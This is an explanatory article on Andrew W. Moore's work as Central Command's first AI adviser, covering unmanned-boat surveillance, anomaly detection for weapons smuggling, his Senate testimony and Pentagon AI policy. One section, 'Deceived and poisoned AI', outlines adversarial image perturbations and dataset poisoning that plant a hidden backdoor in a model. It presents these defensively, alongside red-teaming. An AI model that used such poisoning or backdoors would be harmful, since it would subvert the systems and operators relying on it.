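# Andrew W. Moore as AI adviser to US Central Command

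## How Andrew Moore came to advise Central Command

In April 2023, computer scientist Andrew W. Moore became United States Central Command's first adviser on artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, cloud computing and data analytics. He had alternated between jobs at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, where he ran the cloud business's AI division until January 2023.

Central Command (CENTCOM) directs American military operations in the Middle East and in Central and South Asia from MacDill Air Force Base in Tampa, Florida. It is a combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services in one region or for one function. The combatant commands fight the wars, while services such as the Army and Navy man and train the forces, as Gregory Allen explained in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank.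 Gen. Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command from 2022 to 2025, was its commander when Moore arrived.

The command wanted AI in large part to help it watch a very large area. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which Moore made his name, software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Computer vision software identifies objects in images and video. The images may come from unmanned systems, which are boats, aircraft or vehicles with no crew aboard, steered remotely by a person or by their own software. Situational awareness means knowing what is present in an area, what it is doing and whether that is normal. To judge what is normal, software learns the area's usual activity, called its pattern of life, from past data. Anomaly detection then flags departures from this pattern, and data fusion combines information from separate sensors and databases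 into one picture.

None of this requires a machine to use force. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A system with a human in the loop needs a person's approval before each action.

### Robots, medicine sales and search

Moore's doctoral dissertation at Cambridge, *Efficient memory-based learning for robot control* (1990), dealt with a robot that starts with no information about its own mechanics. His system recorded each state the robot was in, the action it took and the behaviour that followed. In a new situation, the program recalled the closest earlier one and used it to predict the effect of a proposed action. It could also use these records to suggest an action likely to reach a given goal. The dissertation also covered noisy sensors, changing surroundings and when a robot should experiment rather than get on with the task.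 Moore then moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he argued in *Fast, Robust Adaptive Control by Learning only Forward Models* that a robot should learn from few trials, even if that required more computation and memory.

The command's announcement of Moore's appointment, CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023), wrongly dates his doctorate to 2001. Cambridge's own record shows that he submitted his dissertation in October 1990. A Markle Foundation biography dates the degree to 1991 and his arrival on the Carnegie Mellon faculty to 1993, after two years of postdoctoral research. The command may have confused him with a namesake, though this is a guess. The University of Cambridge's *Andrew W. Moore* is the staff page of a professor of networked systems who received a Cambridge doctorate in 2001.

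At Carnegie Mellon, Moore's research group, the Auton Lab, applied statistics to very large datasets. RoboticsTomorrow's *Google VP Named Dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science* (2014) lists work on manufacturing methods, finding distant asteroids, and detecting a bioterrorist attack early from sales of over-the-counter medicines. The medicine project resembles what Central Command later wanted done with ships, because in both cases nearly all of the data reflects innocent activity, and analysts must know what is normal before they can interpret an unusual cluster.

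Moore took leave from Carnegie Mellon in 2006 to found Google's Pittsburgh engineering office, which grew to hundreds of employees under him. In 2011 he became vice president of engineering for Google Commerce, where his engineers worked on advertising, shopping and search. He returned to the university in August 2014 as dean of its School of Computer Science.

### Project Maven and the objections of 2018

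While he was dean, Moore became a regular voice on military uses of AI. He contributed to the fact-finding for a September 2017 naval advisory report on autonomous and unmanned systems. In a talk on global security that year, he said autonomous drones could now keep watch on "pretty much the whole world" if the country wanted that, but added that he was not recommending it. He also raised the idea of digital assistants for commanders, like those Google and Amazon sell to households. In March 2018 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank with close ties to the armed forces, announced a task force on AI and national security, co-chaired by Moore and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense.

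Work's name mattered because he was reportedly the driving force behind Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 as its first large-scale use of computer vision on drone footage. The software was meant to pick out items of interest that analysts otherwise had to find by watching the video. Google was helping with the analysis, and this leaked in early 2018. According to Business Insider, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking management to cancel its involvement, and about a dozen resigned.

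In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven principles for the company's use of AI, including a promise never to build AI-enhanced weapons. Google eventually withdrew from Maven but kept some military customers, since the principles allowed services such as email and data storage. By 2023 it was one of four vendors on the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud computing contract, according to DefenseScoop's *US Central Command recruits former Google Cloud leader and AI expert*.

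A few months after the principles came out, Google Cloud announced that Moore would replace Fei-Fei Li as its head of AI. It mentioned his deanship and his earlier years at Google, but not the task force. Business Insider reported his role on the task force and quoted a former employee who had opposed Maven and called the appointment "a punch in the face" to everyone who had signed the letter. Such critics objected that Google, having just promised to keep its AI out of weapons, was giving its cloud AI division to the man who co-chaired the task force with Maven's reputed founder.

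It is hard to tell how many people at Google felt this way. Business Insider quoted only one person, unnamed, and predicted that veterans of the protest would have questions. It did not report that Moore had worked on Maven himself. Five years later, in an interview for Defense One's *CENTCOM Hires AI Guru from Google*, he said he had done some work on the project and praised it for giving tools to people close to the mission. The article does not date that work, so he could have done it while he was dean, during his second spell at Google or in the months after he left.

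Moore took over Google Cloud's AI division in January 2019, according to the company's biography, *Andrew W. Moore*. The division sold other businesses a general platform for building machine learning models, a computer vision suite, software for call centres and logistics, and a system for spotting money laundering. He also continued his government work. He was a member of the congressionally mandated National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and led its research section, according to his biography in Vanderbilt University's *Summit Speakers*. In May 2022 he testified on military AI before a Senate subcommittee.

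### The appointment of April 2023

Moore left Google in January 2023 to look for projects where he could have a large effect, he told Defense One. In the article's headline he comes "from Google", but he had left about three months earlier. He had also founded a start-up, Lovelace AI, to supply AI for national security work.

Central Command was looking for technical people in general, and had no opening for an AI adviser, when Andrew Moore got in touch. "He happened to reach out", its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore (no relation), told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *CENTCOM hires former Google Cloud exec as first-ever AI, robotics advisor*. She said that the regional combatant commands each had a chief data officer, but none had a designated AI expert. Andrew Moore also talked with Kurilla about new techniques for finding patterns in data, and about linking the command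 with the companies and universities developing them.

Central Command announced the hire on 19 April 2023. Al-Monitor described it as the first time a regional combatant command had brought in a technology industry veteran as a top AI adviser. It also called the hire a win for the military's relations with Silicon Valley, after years in which disputes over autonomous systems had made recruiting harder. That seems fair given the 2018 Maven protests at Google, since Moore had volunteered and was the sort of executive the protesters did not want working with the Pentagon.

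The command announced that Moore would advise its leaders on applying AI, machine learning, robotics, network architecture and data analytics to their missions. It said he would also help its innovation task forces, which were trying out unmanned systems, AI and cloud computing "on the edge". Edge computing processes data close to the sensors instead of in distant data centres, which helps where connections are slow or unreliable.

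Schuyler Moore said the new adviser would help the command adopt AI, collect and structure its data, and choose algorithms and networks. She also wanted him to have room to look over the command's problems and point out technology that nobody there had considered. He would help fit the command's work into two larger efforts in Washington. One was Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and forces of all the services. The other was the programme of the Chief Digital and AI Office, which the Pentagon had set up in 2022 to lead its work on data and AI. In 2023 the office was running four exercises on sharing data at high speed. Schuyler Moore planned first to take him to the region, within a couple of months, to show him the full range of problems.

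Moore's own description, in an interview with Fox News, was narrower. He hoped to help the military borrow methods like those in commercial software that predicts how much stock a shop will need and detects even small fluctuations.

Andrew Moore's title was "advisor", and the announcement gave him no staff, budget or authority to buy anything. Schuyler Moore was responsible for running the command's innovation efforts. She had become its first chief technology officer the year before, after working as chief strategy officer of Task Force 59, the Navy unit that tests unmanned systems and AI in the Middle East. Her biography in the Middle East Institute's *MEI Defense Leadership Series Episode 20* credits her with securing more than $20 million for the unit and developing its method for finding, testing and fielding new tools quickly. The command already had a technology programme and someone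 in charge of it when Andrew Moore arrived, which matters when tracing his influence.

### Pay, hours and the end of the post

The announcement did not mention a salary, working hours or a term. The best clue to these is Moore's Vanderbilt biography, which calls him a "Special Government Employee" advising Central Command. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) applies that term to people the government takes on for temporary duties, full-time or intermittent, for at most 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. If Moore held that status from the start, the post took up well under half of his year, which would fit with his running a company at the same time. Whether the government paid him remains unknown.

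No public account confirms that the planned visit to the region took place.

It is equally unclear when the appointment ended. The command's last announcement to mention Moore appears to be the one from 1 December 2023 about hiring Michael Foster as chief data officer the month before (CENTCOM, 2023). In it, Kurilla named Andrew Moore as the command's current adviser, alongside Schuyler Moore. Two weeks later, Dropbox welcomed Andrew Moore to its board and said he had joined Central Command earlier that year.

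After that the evidence is indirect. Schuyler Moore, a Navy reservist, left when the Navy mobilised her for service overseas. CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Announces New Chief Technology Officer* (2025), which named her successor in February 2025, does not mention Andrew Moore. The Vanderbilt biography, which accompanied a conference on 10–11 April 2025, describes him in the present tense as advising the command. Speakers often send in old biographies, so this is weak evidence that he was still serving that spring. Kurilla gave up the command later in 2025.

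A year after the conference, SiliconANGLE's *Startup Lovelace targets contextual AI engine at mission-critical use cases* (2026) described Moore as a former head of AI at Google's cloud division, a dean at Carnegie Mellon and Central Command's first AI adviser. The first two jobs had ended long before, which suggests that the third had ended too, but neither the article nor the command has so far given a date for his departure.

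## AI and unmanned systems for watching the Middle East

When Moore joined Central Command in April 2023, three task forces there were already testing unmanned systems: the Navy's Task Force 59, the Air Force's Task Force 99 and the Army's Task Force 39. Brig. Gen. John Cogbill, the command's deputy director of operations, told the podcast Building the Base that the first was created because the United States had turned its attention to the Pacific and had far fewer ships and aircraft in the Middle East than five or ten years earlier. Cheap sensors could cover some of the gaps.

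### The three task forces

The Navy set up Task Force 59 in 2021 under its Fifth Fleet in Bahrain. Schuyler Moore, the task force's former chief strategy officer, explained its purpose in CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Chief Technology Officer Schuyler Moore* (2022), the transcript of a Pentagon briefing. She said one destroyer patrolling the Red Sea was like one police car patrolling California. With unmanned boats spread across the water, the Navy could send its few crewed ships where something looked wrong.

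Eckstein (2022), in *Navy boosting USV presence, network capability in Middle East*, reported that the Navy planned to have 20 unmanned boats in the region and expected partner countries to contribute 80 more. Some of the early boats were Saildrones, which run on wind and solar power and could stay at sea for more than 200 days. Iranian vessels briefly captured two of them in September 2022 and returned them without their cameras, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Schuyler Moore said one such incident cost a couple of hundred dollars and prompted the team to consider how to wipe data remotely. In a more basic lesson, nobody answered when the task force's director of operations asked the engineers, just before one device went into the water, whether it was waterproof.

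In 2023 the command launched Operation Gatekeeper, in which American and partner boats watched 18,000 square kilometres of the North Arabian Sea, about the size of Kuwait. Kurilla (2024) told Congress that this was the world's largest multinational operational use of unmanned boats, and that it allowed a continuous presence that crewed ships could not provide. The size of the area does not indicate how many smugglers the boats found. Correll (2023) reported that by October 2023 the Navy was also using unmanned systems to track Iranian ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

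Task Force 99 started in October 2022 at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, with a team of eight. Kurilla wanted it to do with aerial drones what Task Force 59 was doing with boats. By February 2023 it had completed its first successful test of small drones suitable for surveillance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *TF99*. A year later it was testing aircraft that could fly for days, and 3D-printed drones, some of which cost as little as $3,000 and took eight hours to build. Air Forces Central, the command's air component, came to rely on the unit for surveillance when Yemen was a high priority, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics.

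The Army's Task Force 39 worked on 3D printing, unmanned supply vehicles and defences against drones, which had less to do with watching the region. One early project was a training program that Sgt. Mickey Reeve, a National Guard soldier in Saudi Arabia, had written in his spare time so that teams could rehearse defending their base against drones. In December 2022 Schuyler Moore listed the unit among the task forces already set up, while Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that it would start shortly.

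### The exercises

More sensors produced more data, and the command used exercises to learn how to handle it. Scarlet Dragon began as an exercise of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Central Command joined as the corps's higher headquarters, so its staff had to learn the corps's software, including the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The command planned its own version, Scarlet Dragon Oasis, for the end of January 2023. Cogbill said this work evolved into Digital Falcon Oasis, which the command runs about every 90 days with live data and realistic scenarios.

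Each round follows about a month of intensive software development. Staff use the tools and tell the engineers what breaks, and the engineers have until the next round to fix it. Schuyler Moore said at the 2024 CSIS event that the two groups seemed to have trouble understanding each other at first. One user told her that a tool was the worst they had ever used, and she was glad to learn this before the command had spent years on the tool. She counted a tool as a success only if a user agreed that it had saved time, made them safer or helped them do their job.

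The reported results are mostly general. Kurilla told Congress in 2024 that the command used the resulting software every day and that it had helped to stop "numerous" attacks by Iran's network of armed groups. In *Statement from General Michael “Erik” Kurilla* (2025), he added that commanders could draw on live data from more than 170 sources. The command was also testing computer vision tools that let staff train their own models with little programming. Figures on how often the software found something analysts would have missed, or raised a false alarm, would be more useful. No dates or results have turned up for Desert Guardian, another exercise linked with the command's technology programme.

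### The task forces in the war with Iran

In late February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and the boats took on new jobs. In late March, Task Force 59 began using the Corsair, a 24-foot unmanned boat, in the region. In June, a Corsair found the two crew members of an Apache helicopter that had come down off Oman. They climbed aboard, and it carried them to where a helicopter could pick them up, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *What to know about the unmanned drone boat* (2026).

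A month later, three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance site at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. Central Command called it the first American use of sea drones in combat. *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) traced how the mission expanded from surveillance to include strikes. Task Force 59 had formed Unmanned Task Group 59.1 in January 2024, and boats from Aqaba, Jordan, had gone into the Red Sea to observe the pattern of life there.

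The credit for the July attack is a little unclear because CENTCOM (2026) gives it to Task Force Scorpion Strike, an attack drone squadron that the command's special operations headquarters set up about eight months earlier. Scorpion Strike and Task Force 59 overlap. In December 2025 Task Force 59 operated a Scorpion Strike drone that took off from the USS Santa Barbara, according to Seapower Magazine's *CENTCOM Launches First-Ever Multinational Attack Drone Task Force* (2026). In August 2026 the command announced a successor, Task Force Falcon Strike, and began inviting regional partners to join.

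Task Force 59 is still at work, and Brad Cooper, the admiral who oversaw its creation, has led Central Command since 2025. Less is known about Task Forces 39 and 99. Kurilla reported in June 2025 that both were testing and fielding equipment, which appears to be the latest public confirmation that Task Force 39 was active. In April 2026 Air Forces Central awarded a contract worth up to $270 million for solar-powered surveillance drones that can fly for 75 hours. This continues the kind of work Task Force 99 was doing, but it is unclear whether the unit itself will fly the drones.

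In the opinion piece *The Navy Is Making Progress on Unmanned Vessels*, Servello (2026) gives Task Force 59 considerable credit. He writes that not every experiment worked, but the Navy learned to run unmanned boats alongside crewed ships and combine their sensor data. He complains that the Navy still has to decide which missions the boats should have and who will train the crews and maintain the equipment.

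### Looking for weapons shipments

In April 2023, Andrew and Schuyler Moore told Fox News that one use for the AI and unmanned systems was finding illegal weapons shipments around Iran. Schuyler Moore had described much of the same method at the Pentagon four months earlier.

1. Cameras and other sensors on unmanned boats and buoys, possibly thousands of them, collect images and other data. The command adds commercial and military data from elsewhere.
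2. Computer vision software sorts the vessels in the images into types, such as fishing boats, commercial ships and warships.
3. A model trained on past traffic compares each vessel with what is normal for its type and location. Schuyler Moore's example was a fishing boat in waters where people seldom fish, with no fishing equipment on board.
4. An analyst looks at the vessels that the software has flagged and decides which deserve a check. The command can then send a destroyer or aircraft to a small area instead of having it patrol a whole sea.

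The order can vary. In the Fox News version, the traffic model first narrows down the ships, and computer vision then helps analyze images of the remaining ships faster.

Schuyler Moore divided progress towards this into "crawl, walk, run". At the crawl stage, the command has a sensor that can take a picture. At the walk stage, software can identify what is in the picture. At the run stage, it also has the context: where a vessel came from, where it is going and whether that is normal. Andrew Moore's 2017 remark that drones could watch most of the world was about the first stage, where he saw no "technology gap", according to Business Insider. In the same talk he treated the later stages as unsolved, saying it was an open question whether digital assistants could clear up the "fog of war" for commanders without burying them in information.

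The run stage is especially hard around Iran. Schuyler Moore said that smugglers there use many kinds of vessel that are not warships and do not fly the Iranian flag. A ship's type is therefore little help in deciding whether it is suspicious, so the software has to analyse its behaviour.

She also said that an unmanned boat might collect "thousands and thousands of hours" of video or images, and that computer vision could cut the time an analyst needs to go through them from many hours to 45 minutes. She introduced this with "you can imagine", so it is best read as an illustration. An analyst who watched 45 minutes of a 1,000-hour recording would see less than 0.1 per cent of it. The saving depends on the software picking the right 45 minutes, and she gave no figure for how much it missed.

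### Smugglers and shop stock

Andrew Moore's comparison with software that forecasts a shop's stock works well for the first half of the problem, which is learning what is normal. Ships, like shoppers, follow routines that depend on the season, the weather and the day of the week, and there is plenty of data to learn them from.

It works less well for the second half. A shop learns within days whether a forecast was right, because it counts what it sold, and it can use every result to improve the model. The Navy learns whether a vessel carried weapons only if somebody searches it, so confirmed cases are few and come mostly from vessels that already looked suspicious. Smugglers who get through leave no record of the model's mistake. Anomaly detection avoids part of this problem because it needs examples only of normal traffic, but the unusual behavior it finds is often legal; for example,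 a fishing boat may be in odd waters because its engine failed.

Shoppers also have no reason to fool a stock forecast, but smugglers have a reason to fool a surveillance system, and they can adapt easily. If a boat without fishing gear attracts attention, they can put nets on deck. If one route triggers a search, they can send the next cargo along another, among the ordinary traffic.

War makes the learned pattern less reliable. By late 2026 the Strait of Hormuz was mined, the US was blockading Iranian ports, and there were competing instructions about which routes were safe, according to Newsweek's *Iran's Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly*. On 29 November the command struck an unmanned Iranian boat that it suspected of laying mines. Under these conditions, a model trained on 2023 traffic would flag many innocent ships as abnormal, and its training data might include few or no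 boats like the one struck. Shops had a similar problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when past sales became a poor guide to demand, but they could retrain their models on new sales figures within weeks.

### Why most alerts would be false

Even a good model would produce mostly false alarms, because smugglers are rare. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the software examines 10,000 vessel tracks a day, of which 10 belong to smugglers. It detects 90% of the smugglers and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent vessels.

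It then correctly flags 9 of the 10 smugglers (90%), misses one, and raises about 100 false alerts (1% of 9,990). About 8% of the 109 alerts are correct.

This is still a large improvement on searching at random, where only one vessel in 1,000 would be a smuggler. An analyst could feasibly check 109 vessels in a day, but not 10,000. But a captain who treated an alert as proof would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

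| Invented case | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Software detects every smuggler | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Software flags 0.1% of innocent vessels instead of 1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Half of the smugglers it used to catch learn to look normal | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| A second check on images keeps 90% of correct alerts and removes 90% of false ones | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |

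Cutting false alarms greatly raises the share of correct alerts, while detecting every smuggler barely changes it. This is a good argument for combining traffic data with images, as the command planned to do. The last row is optimistic, however, because it assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, and a fishing boat with a broken engine might look odd both on the map and in the photograph.

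### What began before Moore

Most of this work was under way before Andrew Moore arrived. All three task forces existed when he was appointed, as DefenseScoop noted in its report on his hiring. The plan for a fleet of 100 boats existed by October 2022, and the method for finding smugglers existed by that December. The quarterly exercises began in January 2023.

Operation Gatekeeper and Unmanned Task Group 59.1 came later in Andrew Moore's first year or so, and he could have advised on either. No known public source links them, or any other system, to his advice. In May 2023, a month after hiring him, the command published CENTCOM's *CENTCAST Episode 11* (2023), a podcast in which, according to its description, Schuyler Moore was leading the command's efforts on AI, machine learning, robotics and cloud computing. The description does not mention Andrew Moore. Kurilla's 2024 statement to Congress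 refers to the hiring of an unnamed "AI & Robotics Advisor" and predicts that the adviser and the new chief data officer "will enable our digital modernization". Andrew Moore had been in the post for eleven months by then, but Kurilla still described his contribution in the future tense. Advice on algorithms or data might well leave no public trace, so he may have had more influence than these documents record.

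## Moore's case for adopting military AI faster

Andrew Moore made his fullest public case for military AI on 3 May 2022, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. He was still at Google, eleven months before Central Command hired him. He testified alongside Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The hearing was about AI in computer attack and defence, so many of his examples concern networks, but he drew lessons for the whole Pentagon. He returned to some of those lessons in his April 2023 interview with Defense One.

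### Ahead but losing ground

Senator Joe Manchin asked Moore whether the United States was behind, in the hunt or at the cutting edge. Moore replied, "We are ahead. We are losing ground" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace*, 2022). He was most worried about "our structures". Large-scale automation forces an organisation to change how it works, and he thought companies were better at this than the government.

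Moore gave no figures for the lost ground. Lohn, who said he had tried to study the question directly, also thought the US was ahead and China was gaining. Horvitz worried most about fitting AI into the Pentagon's everyday work. Asked to grade the department, he gave most of the country a D or perhaps a C minus, but praised the Pentagon's efforts to catch up. Lohn would have graded it a little higher. Moore, who gave no grade, admired the people in the military who were willing to try new things, but feared "lots of talk" without a concerted effort.

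He wanted a strong central office to lead that effort. The Pentagon had just chosen Craig Martell, from the ride-hailing company Lyft, as the first head of its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). Moore asked the senators to support Martell, because "you cannot just magic AI on top of existing systems". Martell had admitted he did not yet know "what levers to pull", according to Breaking Defense's *Google exec pushes lawmakers to support Pentagon’s AI efforts* (2022). The Pentagon was asking Congress for about $384 million for 2023 to fund three AI efforts linked to the office.

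In his written testimony, *Statement of Dr. Andrew Moore* (2022), Moore gave an example of what had to change. If an AI system finds 27 new threats, the department needs people who can quickly rank and deal with them. Better detection is of little use to an organisation that cannot respond at a similar pace. Moore contrasted this quick response with the "waterfall" approach, in which an organisation plans a project at length and then works through it in stages. Google, he wrote, patches a newly discovered threat within 24 hours, has a permanent solution in two weeks and then writes up what went wrong.

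### Shipping containers and a metal alloy

Moore also complained that the Pentagon kept its data in separate silos. He asked the senators to imagine three databases. One tracks shipping containers around the world, another lists each container's contents, and a third records the materials in each product. Each could look unremarkable by itself, but together they might show that products containing the same metal alloy are all heading to one country through different ports, perhaps because a buyer is splitting up a large order to hide it.

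At the hearing, he recommended knowledge graphs for this kind of work. A knowledge graph stores things such as containers, companies and ports as points, and the relations between them as links. Software can follow the links from the alloy to the product, the container and the port. To build one, engineers must work out which records refer to the same thing, which is difficult when one database identifies a container by its number and another by its shipper.

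Combining more data also produces more coincidences. Software that compares 1,000 alloys with 200 destination countries checks 200,000 pairs. If it flags any pattern that would arise by chance in one pair out of 1,000, it will flag about 200 meaningless ones. Moore wanted the software to help analysts spot trends, so they would have to identify and discard the meaningless ones, and he stressed that they would need training.

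### The drone and the money launderers

To explain the power of AI to the senators, Moore described a hypothetical attack by a "lowly drone" on an American battle fleet. The drone is badly outgunned, but it can search more than a trillion possible trajectories in a second, taking account of the sun, misleading changes of direction and perhaps even a flock of seagulls. The fleet therefore faces the worst of a trillion attacks instead of a typical one.

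Being able to search many approaches helps the attacker. If only one approach in a billion would get through, a drone that chose at random would almost certainly fail, but a search of a trillion approaches would find about a thousand that work, and the drone needs only one. This assumes that the drone's software can accurately predict how the fleet will respond. If it cannot, the drone may choose an approach that fails against the real fleet. The fleet can also run the same search in advance and close the gaps it finds, which is a good reason for the defender to want AI too.

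Moore used money launderers as an example of opponents who learn. Google's software looked for criminal transfers among millions of legitimate ones, and he told Defense One that launderers quickly countered every new method of catching them. He expected opponents in the Middle East to do the same, so he argued that people using a tool had to be able to fix it "within hours" instead of waiting three months for a vendor's next release.

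Suppose opponents take two weeks to find a way around a tool. If a repair takes 13 weeks, the tool works for two weeks out of every 15, or 13% of the time. If a repair takes six hours, the tool works 98% of the time. A mediocre tool that users can repair may therefore be worth more than an excellent one that they cannot. But users can start the repair only when they notice that the tool has stopped working, which may take months if no one records its misses.

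### Building tools in hours

Moore gave the senators a timetable for responding to a major new cyberattack. The military would gather the right people in about an hour, and they would ideally build a defence in less than a day. After a week or two they would only be double-checking the patches and making sure the attack could not happen again. His "nightmare" was that officials would instead start a procurement process to find a contractor.

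Moore wrote that this was "not a procurement issue". He thought leaders should ask whether AI tools inside the department could solve a problem, and teams should be able to build or adapt a tool in hours or days, for instance to find a ship lost at sea. Not everyone on these teams could be a programmer, so the tools had to be easy to use.

A team can build something in a day only if the department has already done the slower work of buying a computing platform, cleaning up the data and giving the team access to both. Moore recognised this, since in the same statement he asked for investment in cloud migration and in curating datasets.

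Lohn told the senators about another delay. Software makers often have a patch ready before they disclose a flaw, he said, but customers are slow to install it because it might break a working system. The same could happen with Moore's repairs. A team might write one in an afternoon and then need much longer to be sure it was safe to use.

### A central office and tools from the bottom up

In 2022 Moore asked for a "centralized effort" across the department. A year later he praised Western industries for adopting AI from the bottom up, and said that helping Central Command's operators develop their own applications would be an essential part of his job.

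These ideas mostly fit together. Moore told the senators that a few well-resourced organisations should make secure "Lego blocks" from which relative novices could build AI systems. On this model, a central office provides the computing, security and shared data, while people near the mission decide what to build. An inventive sailor in Bahrain still cannot get another service's radar data unless someone with authority over both services makes them share it. But staff in Washington may not know that a ship detector keeps confusing two kinds of local fishing boat.

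The two conflict over testing and control. If a unit changes a model in an afternoon, the central office has no time to check it, and requiring a check would make the repair take longer than a few hours. Without central control, ten units might build ten versions of the same ship detector, each with its own mistakes. Moore did not say, in his testimony or the interview, who should make the final decision. The change of emphasis may partly reflect his audience, since senators could fund a central office, while Central Command was a field headquarters that wanted its own tools.

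### Deceived and poisoned AI

Lohn warned the subcommittee that AI systems have weaknesses of their own. Lohn (2022) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* that an attacker can change a few pixels in an image so that a detector misses an object or mistakes it for something else. An enemy might use this to hide part of an invading force or to send autonomous drones towards the wrong targets. Attackers can also tamper with the data or existing models that developers use to build a new system. Lohn wrote that it takes "surprisingly few" malicious volunteers or low-paid online workers to corrupt a dataset and give an attacker a hidden way to control the model.

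Moore acknowledged that there were few public reports of such attacks outside the laboratory, and that it was unclear how well they would work in the field. But he expected them as soon as AI proved its value on the battlefield. He also noted that companies often develop products that nobody is trying to sabotage, while the Pentagon always has an adversary. One of his favourite examples of Google's military work was a system that looks for corrosion in drone photographs of Navy ships, a task in which nobody is trying to fool the AI.

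Moore agreed that the threat was real. He said that poisoning an AI system had sounded like science fiction five years earlier, but he had since had to deal with it at Google. He mainly argued that novices should build on platforms with security guarantees, and that the Pentagon should use a secure cloud instead of old hardware. Lohn replied that novices also download open-source models and datasets, which may be less secure, and suggested that the government help fund cleaning them up.

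A secure platform helps against intruders, unpatched software and, if its owner checks what goes in, tampered models. It does little against an enemy who paints a misleading pattern on a truck, because the camera takes an accurate picture, the software runs as intended, and the model still gets the answer wrong. Moore's fast repairs could even add to the risk. If a team retrains its model every day on new data from the field, an enemy can plant misleading examples there. Horvitz recommended red-teaming, in which testers think up attacks before an enemy does. This addresses the problem more directly but also takes time.

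### Google Cloud and Lovelace

Moore's advice suited his employer, Google. He was fairly restrained at the hearing, where he told the senators that the Pentagon should build on a secure cloud but "not on my cloud, necessarily". In writing, he promoted Vertex AI, Google's machine learning platform. He claimed that training a model on platforms like it took nearly 80% fewer lines of code, and that data scientists could build and train models five times faster on Vertex AI than with traditional notebooks.

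By the time he joined Central Command, Moore had founded Lovelace, a start-up that sells much of what he had recommended to the senators. Its product, Elemental, joins scattered data into a knowledge graph that AI agents can search. Its public sources include shipping data, logistics information and satellite imagery. Moore told SiliconANGLE that he had the idea for Elemental while at Google, so he may already have had it in mind when he testified.

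Lovelace AI (2025) announced that it had raised its first round of funding to develop and deploy data fusion for defence and commercial customers. Its advisers include H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, and Diane Greene, a former chief executive of Google Cloud. Lovelace said these advisers would first focus on finance, defence and other fields where a wrong decision can have serious consequences.

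The company's performance figures are its own claims. Lovelace (2026) advertised "1000x greater investigative power" and more than 99.5% accuracy in identifying entities. Moore told SiliconANGLE that the system could answer investigative questions with about a thousandth as many tokens as other methods need (tokens are the small units of text that language models process). In the Pittsburgh Technology Council's *Love Lace*, he said that his team of about 20 engineers and scientists had found a way to make AI "100 times faster". The figures may measure different things, and neither article names the systems he compared. Lovelace takes in about a billion facts a week, so if it attached 0.5% of them to the wrong person, company or ship, it would make five million mistakes a week.

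Moore's business interests don't make his argument wrong, but they are a reason to want independent evidence that shared platforms are as secure as he suggested and that the benefits of joining so much data outweigh the drawbacks. Lohn, who had no cloud service to sell, agreed that China was gaining on the US. Moore's complaint about waiting for vendors also applied to companies like his own, and Lovelace now installs its software inside customers' systems instead of asking them to send in their data. No known public source shows that Central Command bought anything from Lovelace.

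### AI in the Pentagon in 2026

The Pentagon's leaders now talk about speed much as Moore did. Emil Michael, its research chief, has said that the department historically deployed too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. On 9 January 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued three memos on AI, data and innovation. They included seven "pace-setting projects" and orders to open access to data, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

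The Department of War (2026) called in its AI strategy for each project to have a single accountable leader, an aggressive timetable and rapid rounds of trial and error. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, said "Speed wins" in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He told Cameron Stanley, the new head of the CDAO, to find ways to measure how fast the projects deployed AI and to report on this at least monthly.

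The Pentagon has gone furthest in giving people AI tools. In December 2025 it introduced GenAI.mil, a platform that lets staff use commercial models. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used the platform, and about 500,000 used it nearly every day, according to an official's conference remarks reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). At the start of 2025, only about 80,000 had been using generative AI. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher figure from another official. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since the users in one week cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform, but the lower one may have been out of date.

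Staff had also used GenAI.mil to make 100,000 AI agents by April. This is close to the bottom-up building that Moore wanted, although the platform is partly for back-office work and the total does not measure how many of the agents are useful. More than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System, the data and command software that Central Command tried out in its exercises, according to Harper.

The central office still exists, but it is harder to see who runs its programmes. On 13 November the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office and said that its existing programmes would continue (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now names only Stanley and his deputy. An anonymous source told Vincent that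 the director of the Maven Smart System had left the job and that several other senior posts were empty. The Pentagon would not say who was in charge of Maven. Moore's demand for high-level support looks largely met, since the department's leaders have also ordered that Maven become a program of record, with a lasting place in the budget. It is less clear whether the office has enough senior staff to use that support.

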